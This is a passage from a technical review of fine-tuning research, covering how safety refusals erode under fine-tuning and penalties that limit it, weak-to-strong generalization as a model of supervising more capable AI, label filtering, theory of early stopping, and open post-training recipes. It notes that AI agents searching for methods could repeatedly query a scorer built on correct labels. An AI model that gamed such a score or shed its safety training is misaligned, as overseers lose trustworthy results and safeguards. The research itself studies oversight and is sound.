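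That result holds for one epoch. When training continued, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, apparently because the model had learned other features that served the same purpose. So this penalty works best with early stopping.

Penalties toward $w_0$ also have no effect on the first training step. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a similar constraint and warns that the earliest steps could damage safety before the constraint begins to act. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

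Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that matter most to old behavior, has had mixed results. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues used three harmless tasks and three model families to test it alongside other methods for reducing forgetting. All the methods led to less compliance with harmful requests than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), however, elastic weight consolidation made a Llama 3.1 model less safe.

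### Adding safety examples

The best method in Alssum and colleagues' comparison stores a set $B$ of unsafe prompts together with the safe model's output scores for them. It then trains on

$$L(w) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}\,\big\|f_w(x)-f_{w_0}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $f_w(x)$ contains the scores that the model converts into probabilities. This is a penalty on behavioral distance, measured on the prompts where a change would be dangerous. It leaves the model free to change its behavior on the new task.

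Matching the safe model's full output also takes fewer safety examples than ordinary training. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a KL penalty on ten safety examples gave a harmfulness score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for ordinary training on the same ten. Ordinary training needed at least 100 examples to reach similar safety.

Simply mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data is less dependable. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, harmful responses from GPT-3.5 fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. *DataRx* (2026) reports that gains in safety generally came with more refusals of harmless requests, and that adding more examples from one safety dataset made the models less safe.

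In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), four models learned from answers that were appropriate in a research setting and then behaved badly in a privacy-sensitive one. Adding general safety data, even up to four times the amount of training data, did not reliably prevent this.

### Is safety training easier to lose?

Directly comparing the loss of refusals with the loss of other abilities would require measuring both on the same checkpoints, at equal performance on the new task. None of these experiments does this. Llama-2's rate of harmful responses rose by 16 percentage points after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, and Riemer and colleagues' Qwen models lost a similar 15.4 points on general benchmarks, but the models, data and training methods differ too much for the similarity to mean much.

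Some evidence suggests that safety is not especially fragile. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment was the last behavior to deteriorate during training on bad data, after style and persona. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that ordinary forgetting cannot fully explain the loss of refusals. In its experiments with harmful training data, the updates actively changed the internal directions the model uses to refuse. With such data, the new task directly opposes the old behavior, so staying close to $w_0$ protects refusals only as far as it keeps the model from learning the task.

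When a model is fine-tuned on harmless data, staying close to the safe weights probably protects its refusals about as well as its other abilities. This is often not enough for safety, because a model that answers 16% of harmful requests is no longer a dependable safeguard, even though it would still be useful with slightly worse answers in mathematics. The evidence that lower learning rates help is fairly good, since it comes from several groups and models, but there is only weak evidence on whether fine-tuning erodes safety more or less than other abilities.

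## Weak-to-strong experiments

Training labels can be wrong, and a model more capable than its labelers may become less accurate by learning to agree with them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned about a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. For example, someone who cannot follow a million lines of generated code cannot reliably label it as safe or unsafe. The researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model.

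### The original experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label a separate set of examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, its ceiling. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

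$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A newer network scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A less accurate student can have a higher PGR. Another student scored only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 57.8% because it reached only 63.7% with correct ones.

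The main experiments covered three kinds of task. For the first, the researchers turned 22 text datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In the second, models had to find the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modeling with data from ChatGPT's reward models, where models had to predict which of two responses people preferred.

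| Task | Length of training | Typical PGR | PGR gained by oracle stopping over the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 2 epochs | 20% to over 50% | 15 points |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs | near 0 to over 40% | not reported |
| Reward modeling | 1 epoch | about 10% | 5 points |

Student models almost always outperformed their supervisors. In chess, however, some students with very weak supervisors performed worse after fine-tuning than before it.

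### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Reward-modeling students with much weaker supervisors often got worse within a single epoch because they were learning to predict the supervisor's labels. More data does not prevent this kind of overfitting. Even with unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor, so its PGR would be zero.

How quickly this happens depends on the pattern of the mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of questions correctly. If its mistakes are random, nothing about a question predicts them, so the best guess from the labels is the correct answer to every question. A student with enough data could approach 100% accuracy. But if the supervisor gets exactly the longest 30% of questions wrong, the student can learn that rule and end up at 70%.

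Burns and colleagues simulated supervisors by changing correct labels until the error rate matched that of a real supervisor. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest questions, students overfitted much faster than with a real supervisor's errors. A stopping time that suits one supervisor may therefore be far too late for another that is equally accurate.

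In a more extreme test, the researchers put the supervisor's answer into every prompt, so the student only had to copy it. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Future models may be closer to this case than the GPT-4 family was, because they learn from human text and may become very good at predicting human judgments.

Staying close to the pretrained weights does not necessarily prevent a student from imitating its supervisor. In another experiment, the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The supervisor was a classifier that used some of the same features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes. The student barely improved on the supervisor.

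### What better stopping could gain

On the text tasks, oracle stopping beat stopping on weak labels by 10 points of PGR, so stopping on weak labels achieved about a third of the 15-point gain available.

These figures show what a perfect stopping rule could achieve, but they don't provide one. Burns and colleagues call oracle stopping cheating and say it is not a valid method. They also warn that choosing the best of several noisy measurements slightly overstates accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent random error of half a percentage point. The best-looking checkpoint will appear about 0.8 points better than it is. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart, that adds about 8 points to the PGR. Checkpoints tested on the same questions share much of their error, so the real effect is probably smaller.

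Students also beat their supervisors for reasons other than early stopping. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. On the text tasks, the researchers used weak labels to decide when to stop training, but that rule favors agreement with the supervisor. In chess and reward modeling, where no run stopped early, larger students also agreed with the supervisor less. In the theory of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student can beat its teacher after training to convergence, while *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for stopping early, which is to preserve unrelated features.

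Fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the student model's internal activations, even though its outputs repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. On a subset of the text tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's features averaged 72%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier averaged 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels.

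### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective so that a student could keep its own answer when it disagreed with the supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. Let $\hat f(x)$ be 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The confidence loss is the cross-entropy between $f(x)$ and the target

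$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

The researchers set the threshold so that the student answered "yes" to half of each batch, because "yes" was the correct answer for about half of the questions in their datasets. The weight $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.5 over the first fifth of training, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the student gives it 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. At the start of training the target is 0.8, which pushes the student to change its answer. With $\alpha=0.5$ the target is 0.4, and with $\alpha=0.75$ it is 0.2, so the student can keep answering "no". Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, no weak label can move the target across the threshold. The supervisor therefore has most of its influence early in the run, somewhat as it would with early stopping, but training continues and strengthens the student's own answers.

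With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the advantage of oracle stopping over weak-label stopping from about 15 points to 5 when the gap between the models was large. Adding 15 points to the original 25% would give only 40%, so the ordinary run probably had no checkpoint as good as the model trained with the confidence loss. The comparison is rough because the medians cover different sets of models, but it suggests that changing the training path helped much more than stopping at the best checkpoint would have.

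The confidence loss has a target that depends on the student's current answers, so it is not a penalty toward the pretrained weights. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and its threshold is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The researchers had little success with stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA or averaging the weights during training, though they did not tune these methods carefully. Their list of methods includes no penalty toward the pretrained weights, so the experiments do not compare such a penalty with early stopping.

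### Later experiments with open models

Later researchers have often fixed a short training length in advance instead of searching for the best stopping time. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) kept the two-epoch setting from OpenAI's published code. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained for one epoch to limit overfitting.

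Yao and colleagues asked how much pretraining a student needs before it can beat its supervisor. They tested 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as supervisors. The models judged which responses were more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded. Accuracy then leveled off. A linear classifier's accuracy on the pretrained features predicted success well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data.

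Staying near the pretrained weights therefore helps only if those weights already contain the relevant knowledge. The experiment does not show how far the weights should move, because the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear layer on top. They did vary how long they trained in a simulation with artificial data. Over 2,000 steps, the error of a well-initialized student quickly fell below the supervisor's and then slowly rose back toward it. In simulations for *From Linear to Nonlinear*, longer training sometimes left the student less accurate than its supervisor.

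Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the confidence loss with 12 pairs of open models on 15 text tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% with training. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, and students trained on correct labels averaged 86.3%. Students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

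The students also learned things that training on correct labels did not teach. They correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, although some of those answers may have been lucky. Stopping very early could keep students from learning these things as well as from copying the supervisor's mistakes. In a study of 130 language models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, which could reduce the gains from weak-to-strong training.

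### Filtering and replacing weak labels

A developer can also remove doubtful labels before training, so that the student has fewer mistakes to learn during a long run. The simplest version keeps only the examples the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. Filtering can also remove the difficult questions a student would learn most from. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* therefore improves both the labels and the questions, and reports a PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematics.

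In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They then fine-tuned students on the answers that this network scored highest. The table compares these students with students fine-tuned on the same number of correct labels or randomly selected weak labels. The supervisors had 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and came from the same model families as the students.

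| Student and task | Untrained | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

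Filtering brought students close to or above the results of training on correct labels, except for OLMo in chess. Part of the benefit in chess came from selecting easier puzzles. When the researchers matched the difficulty of the selected puzzles but not the accuracy of their labels, smaller students did better than with random selection, but those with 8 and 14 billion parameters did not.

The untrained scores also show that a student can have a high PGR before any fine-tuning. On general knowledge, OLMo's supervisor scored 43.1%, so the student started with a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measured improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, training on random weak labels recovered 12% of the gain from training on correct labels, and training on trusted weak labels recovered 96%.

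The filter needs correct labels from a related dataset, though not from the task itself. It worked across different sets of multiple-choice questions but became less reliable when the task format changed. People supervising a superhuman model might have correct labels only for easier problems, and the filter would then have to work on harder ones.

Lang and colleagues replaced some weak labels instead of removing them. They trained the student to predict whether it knew the answer to a question, again with correct labels from another dataset. If the student probably knew the answer, they used its answer as the label. Otherwise they used the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR with Qwen-14B as the student.

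| Supervisor | Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, but on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, it left the student worse than the supervisor. Selective labels did best in every case.

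### Methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on a chat-preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

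The researchers' methods mostly reweight, filter or replace weak labels. One of them, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's own internal representations. Another, with a PGR of 0.68, trained for two epochs on the half of the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, then for three epochs on all the labels at half the learning rate. The lower rate kept the weights closer to their values after the first stage while the student learned from the less reliable labels.

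The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR, which a scoring service calculated from correct labels. Choosing methods this way has the same weakness as oracle stopping. Still, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks after the researchers adjusted its settings, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough to correct the labels.

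### Stopping without correct labels

Some stopping rules need neither correct labels nor a validation set. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) proposed one called Label Wave, for classifiers trained on partly mislabeled data, in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*. After each epoch, the rule counts the training examples whose predicted label has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over several epochs and selects the checkpoint where the average reaches its first minimum. If the averages were 4,000, 2,500, 1,800, 2,100 and 2,300, it would select the third checkpoint.

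In experiments with ResNet-18, an image classifier, predictions became steadier while the network learned the main patterns. When it began to fit the mislabeled images, its predictions on correctly labeled ones became unstable too. More than half of the correctly labeled training images no longer had consistently correct predictions. The number of changed predictions was lowest at about the same time as the test error.

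Early stopping may be unnecessary when the label errors are random and the network is large. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes networks trained on 5,600 correctly labeled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. Smaller networks got worse as they memorized the random labels, but larger and deeper ones performed best after fitting every label. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, students trained on labels with random errors also often improved throughout training.

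To use Label Wave with a weak supervisor, a developer would have to count changes in the student's predictions every few steps, because imitation can begin within the first epoch. This is easy on a fixed set of unlabeled questions. The harder problem is that the rule relies on wrong labels disrupting what the model has already learned. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a simple pattern, the student may learn them without this disruption, and the count might keep falling while the student's accuracy declines. Yuan and colleagues tested the rule on noisy labels, not on labels from a weak supervisor.

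## Mathematical models of the stopped student

A network that gives different answers to two almost identical inputs has to magnify the tiny difference between them, which takes a large change in its weights. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) used this fact in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* to prove that a network can fit correct labels while its weights stay near their starting values, but that the weights have to move much further to fit wrong labels.

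### Wrong labels among similar inputs

In their model, the inputs form $K$ tight clusters, and all inputs in a cluster share the same true label, a number between −1 and 1. Some labels in each cluster are then changed to wrong ones. A wide network with one hidden layer starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent. If the share of wrong labels in each cluster is at most an eighth of the smallest gap between two classes' labels, then after at most on the order of $K$ steps, the network predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

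The theorem tolerates 25% wrong labels with two classes labeled −1 and 1, but only about 2.8% with ten evenly spaced classes. Real networks can tolerate much more. In an experiment on handwritten digits with half of the training labels corrupted, a network whose training was stopped early recovered the true labels of nearly all its training images.

When the clusters are tight, the distance the weights move before stopping grows at most with $\sqrt{K}$. To fit two inputs a distance $\varepsilon$ apart whose labels differ by $\delta$, the weights must move at least a constant times $\delta/\varepsilon$, so halving the distance between the inputs roughly doubles the required movement. The researchers point out that this is also a reason to penalize squared distance from the starting weights.

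The theorem requires correct labels to dominate in every cluster, and a weak supervisor's labels may not meet this condition. If the supervisor mislabels a whole cluster, no similar example has the correct label, and the network can learn the wrong label as quickly as a right one.

### Each component has its own speed

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a student that learns from a weaker teacher. Both are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has few units and fits the true function as well as those units allow. The student has far more units, starts with its output weights at zero, and trains on unlimited examples labeled by the teacher.

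We can write the teacher's function as a weighted sum of perpendicular patterns, which the student's features determine. After training time $t$, the student's coefficient on pattern $i$ is

$$c_i(t) = \big(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\,c_i^{\text{teacher}}$$

where $\psi_i$ is the speed at which the student learns that pattern. It has the same role as the curvature in the quadratic case.

Suppose there are two patterns and the true weights are $(1, 0)$, so only the first pattern, the signal, should have any weight. If a teacher has a single feature pointing in the direction $(3, 1)$, its best estimate is $(0.9, 0.3)$. This understates the signal and adds a spurious component, giving a squared error of $0.1^2+0.3^2=0.1$. The student learns the signal at speed 1 and the spurious component at speed 0.01.

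| Training time | Student | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 | (0.894, 0.015) | 0.0115 |
| 50 | (0.900, 0.118) | 0.024 |
| 500 | (0.900, 0.298) | 0.099 |
| Limit | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1 |

At $t=5$ the student has learned almost all of the signal but hardly any of the spurious component. If a student trained on correct labels would make no error, the PGR at this point is about 89%. The stopping time need not be precise, since the student has less than half the teacher's error from about $t=2$ to $t=109$.

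The labels don't distinguish the signal from the teacher's mistake, so the student improves on the teacher only because it learns the mistake more slowly. The difficult part of the proof by Medvedev and colleagues is therefore showing that a sufficiently wide teacher's error lies mostly in patterns that the student learns slowly. In their simulations with 16,384 student units and 16 to 256 teacher units, the best student error was about $1.18\,L^{1.85}$, where $L$ is the teacher's error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For a teacher error of 0.1, the best student error would be about 0.017.

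### How far the student can surpass its teacher

Geometry limits how much the student can improve on its teacher. Suppose the truth is a vector of length 1, and the teacher fits it as well as its features allow, with squared error $L$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the teacher has length $\sqrt{1-L}$. A student that starts at zero and trains toward this teacher never becomes longer than the teacher, so it stays at least $1-\sqrt{1-L}$ away from the truth, and its squared error is at least $L^2/4$.

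Medvedev and colleagues sharpen the limit to

$$L_{\text{student}} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac{3}{4}L^2$$

In the example, the middle expression is 0.0092, and the best stopping time, near $t=7.5$, gives 0.0106. A student can improve greatly on a good teacher but not on a poor one. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's is at least 0.65. The $L^2/4$ limit still applies to the last student in a chain where each is trained on labels from the one before.

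In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) approximated the random errors with deterministic values that closely matched their simulations. In this approximation, the student's error is at least $L^2$, where $L$ is the teacher's error. Stopping at the right time brings the student's error down to that order when the target consists of patterns of a single degree, a measure of their complexity. For inputs with 100 dimensions, a degree-two target and a teacher with a million units, the teacher's error is of order 1/100 and the student's is of order 1/10,000, ignoring constants.

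The gain requires a teacher wide enough to represent the target. Suppose the truth in the example had a third component of 0.5 that the teacher could not represent. The teacher's coefficient on it would be zero, and so would the student's at every stopping time. Both errors would rise by 0.25, to 0.35 for the teacher and about 0.26 for the student at $t=5$. Stopping would still remove the spurious component, but it could not recover the missing one. Oliveira and Paquette show that when part of the target exceeds the teacher's capacity, no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor. When the whole target exceeds it, both models' errors stay of order 1.

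Even with a capable teacher, there may be no single stopping time that suits every part of the target. In one example, the target is mostly a degree-two pattern with a very small degree-four part. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also begun to copy the teacher's degree-four errors about the large part. With $d$ input dimensions, the teacher's error falls as $d^{-3}$ and the best student's as $d^{-5}$, rather than the $d^{-6}$ that squaring the teacher's error would give.

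### Using a penalty instead

A ridge penalty, which draws the student's weights toward zero, can also hold back the spurious component. Since this student starts at zero, the penalty is the same as L2-SP. In the two-pattern example, the best penalty strength is about 0.033 and gives an error of 0.021, twice the error at the best stopping time. Stopping does better because, as in the quadratic case, it holds back the fast pattern less than a uniform penalty does.

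Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied such penalties in linear regression, with teachers that learned from limited, noisy data. A student with a plain ridge penalty can beat the teacher only if the teacher's own penalty was below its optimal strength, which is 0.25 for 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1.

In this model the inputs vary equally in all directions, so every component is learned at the same speed. When the student has plenty of unlabeled inputs, the penalty therefore shrinks all components by the same proportion. Multiplying the teacher $(0.9, 0.3)$ by a factor $s$ gives an error of $1-1.8s+0.9s^2$, which is lowest at $s=1$, so any shrinking increases the error. But shrinking a teacher at $(1.2, 0.4)$ by a quarter halves its error from 0.2 to 0.1. When the student has fewer examples than features, the penalty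 helps only within a limited range of strengths, and sometimes no strength helps.

The result changes when Moniri and Hassani represent good pretraining by making the student's penalty lighter along a direction related to the truth. If that direction is close enough to the right one, the student can surpass even a teacher with the best possible ridge penalty. The improvement again depends on treating the signal and the mistakes unequally, although this model involves no early stopping.

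### Students that cannot express the mistakes

A student can also train to convergence and still beat its teacher if its features cannot reproduce the teacher's errors. Yao and colleagues review a group of theories, including one by Charikar and colleagues from 2024, that measure the gain by how much the two models disagree. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_T$ the teacher and $f_S$ the function closest to the teacher among those the student can represent. If those functions form a convex set that contains the truth, then

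$$\|f_S-f^*\|^2 \le \|f_T-f^*\|^2-\|f_S-f_T\|^2$$

The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the squared disagreement between them. In the example, a student that can use only the signal pattern ends at $(0.9, 0)$ without stopping early. Its squared disagreement with the teacher is 0.09, and its error is $0.1-0.09=0.01$.

This does not make disagreement a useful stopping signal. The untrained student at $(0, 0)$ disagrees with the teacher by 0.9, yet its error is 1. The inequality applies only to the closest fit, and only if the student can represent the truth. Good pretrained features make the second condition more plausible.

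Other theories compare the internal representations of the student and teacher. In work that Oliveira and Paquette summarize, the student inherits the teacher's noise along directions that both models represent and reduces it along others. If the models share most of their features, as two models from the same family may, the student gains less from this noise reduction.

### More data can make stopping more important

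*From Linear to Nonlinear* describes a case where early stopping becomes more necessary as the dataset grows, whereas by the small-data argument it should become less necessary. Each input contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with random noise. The teacher, a linear network, can learn only the easy signals, so it has to guess when the only signal in an input is a hard one. The student is a nonlinear network that could learn both. It learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both, because the teacher labels those inputs correctly from the easy signal.

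When data is scarce, the student can fit the teacher's wrong labels by memorizing the noise in individual examples. Even after fitting every label, it beats the teacher if it has enough data to learn the hard signals as well. Otherwise, it remains about as inaccurate as the teacher.

With abundant data, the student learns the signals before it memorizes the noise, and a well-timed stop gives almost perfect results. By that point, correctly labeled examples have little loss left and contribute little to the gradient. If training continues, wrong labels on inputs with only hard signals begin to dominate the gradient, and the student can unlearn those signals. The paper proves that the student succeeds early on, but reports the later decline only as an observation.

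In a simulation, the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. The fully trained student did about as well as the teacher with 75 training examples and better with 2,000. With 20,000, it became nearly perfect early in training and then got worse. A test on altered images of handwritten digits, with every student trained for 300 epochs, gave a similar but less clear pattern. The student trailed the teacher by 1.4 points with 500 examples, then led by 2.4 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 2,500. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

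Stopping is essential in the random-feature model because the student trains on unlimited data and can represent everything the teacher does. A student with a finite dataset may be able to fit a wrong label without making its predictions on other inputs worse.

### Starting from pretrained weights

In the random-feature models, pretraining can improve the student's features, but the output weights still start at zero, so a student that stays near its starting point stays near a model that always predicts zero. These results support stopping before the student picks up mistakes that take longer to learn, but they do not show that closeness to pretrained weights is valuable in itself. Medvedev and colleagues state that their lower bound does not cover a student that starts from a pretrained output layer or is penalized for moving away from one.

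The formula is easy to extend to that case. If the pretrained coefficient is $c_i^0$, training gives

$$c_i(t) = e^{-\psi_i t}\,c_i^0+\big(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\,c_i^{\text{teacher}}$$

If the pretrained student starts at $(0.5, 0)$, its error at $t=5$ is 0.0108, slightly lower than when it starts from zero. If it starts at $(0.5, 0.4)$ instead, the error at $t=5$ is 0.167, higher than the teacher's, because stopping preserves the student's initial error in the direction that training changes slowly. Staying close to the pretrained weights helps here only when the pretrained model is better than the teacher in the directions that training changes slowly.

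Yao and colleagues start their theoretical student from a pretrained direction and prove that this direction must be close enough to the truth for training on weak labels to succeed. Their guarantee covers starting directions within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the activation function, although in simulations directions up to about 50 degrees away also worked. Their bound on the student's error keeps falling toward a floor set by the supervisor's bias and the learning rate, so it doesn't show any benefit from stopping early. The later rise in error appears only in their simulations.

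Moniri and Hassani come closer to explaining why a short run might protect pretrained knowledge. Their student already has a feature, such as logical reasoning, that is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. The teacher has only an easy, specialized feature, such as the vocabulary of an unfamiliar language. They prove that after one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student learns the easy feature and keeps the hard one. They warn that excessive training could make the student forget the hard feature, but their theorem covers only a single step, so it can't be used to predict when that would happen.

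*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, in a network with separate groups of neurons for different tasks, the student can also lose old features before it learns the new task. During ordinary fine-tuning on the new task's true labels, many neurons for a related old task turn toward the new feature before the new-task neurons have learned it. In a simulation, the old-task neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the new feature after 20 million steps, when the new-task neurons had still not converged.

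Training on the weak model's labels avoided the problem in the same network. The new-task neurons with a favorable start reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, while the old-task neurons stayed at about 1. The method also drew nearly all its inputs from the part of the input space relevant to the new task and transformed the weak labels before using them. The protection therefore came from a different training path, not just from an earlier stop or weaker labels.

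### When the mistakes are learned quickly

Reversing the two speeds in the original example removes the benefit of stopping. The student, starting from zero, now learns the spurious component at speed 1 and the signal at speed 0.01. At $t=5$ it is at $(0.044, 0.298)$, with an error of 1.003, slightly higher than before training. By $t=500$ the error is 0.101 and still falling toward the teacher's 0.1. No stopping time gives a lower error than the teacher's, so training to the end is best.

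A pretrained start at $(0.5, 0)$ does not solve this. The error rises from 0.25 to 0.32 by $t=5$, although full training would reduce it to 0.1. A uniform penalty toward the start has the same weakness, because it also restrains the slow signal more than the fast mistake. To beat the teacher, the developer would have to correct the labels, or change the features or the penalty so that the student learns the signal faster than the mistake.

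A supervisor that fails on the longest questions may be a case of this kind, since length is easy for a language model to detect. The random-feature papers use synthetic data, so they do not show how common such mistakes are among real supervisors. A developer with some correct labels could compute the pretrained model's neural tangent kernel and check whether the supervisor's errors lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which the student learns quickly, or along those with small ones. This check would be informative only for a run short enough that the kernel stays nearly constant.

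## What published training recipes show

Developers who release a model's weights often publish a technical report on how they trained it. These reports show how long developers fine-tune models intended for others to use, and whether they still add a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

Post-training (everything after pretraining) no longer follows one standard order. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that recipes have changed more in the last year than in the three years before it. In 2024, open recipes typically ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By 2026, developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Each stage has its own starting weights, so a model that stays close to the weights its last stage started from may still be far from the pretrained ones.

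### Settings in published recipes

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually detailed and gives separate settings for a reasoning model (Think) and an ordinary assistant (Instruct). Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* covers a three-billion-parameter model. The table also draws on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026) and three Nvidia reports: *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), which describes a research model for calling tools.

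| Model | SFT length | SFT peak learning rate | Preference tuning | KL coefficient in RL | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2 epochs | 0.0001 and 0.00005 | DPO, 1 epoch | 0 | Two SFT runs averaged before DPO |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2 epochs | 0.00008 | DPO, 1 epoch | 0 | Chosen by scores, response length and hands-on tests |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4 epochs | | APO, a variant of DPO | | Checkpoints averaged, with 10% of an earlier one |
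| DeepSeek-V4 | | | | | Distilled from over ten specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3,500 updates | 0.000015 | | | Distilled from specialists |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | | | | | Distilled from specialists in two short stages |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 250 billion tokens | | | | |
| Tool-N1 | | | | 0.001 | |

A blank cell does not mean that the developer skipped the stage or used no penalty.

### Few epochs, many updates

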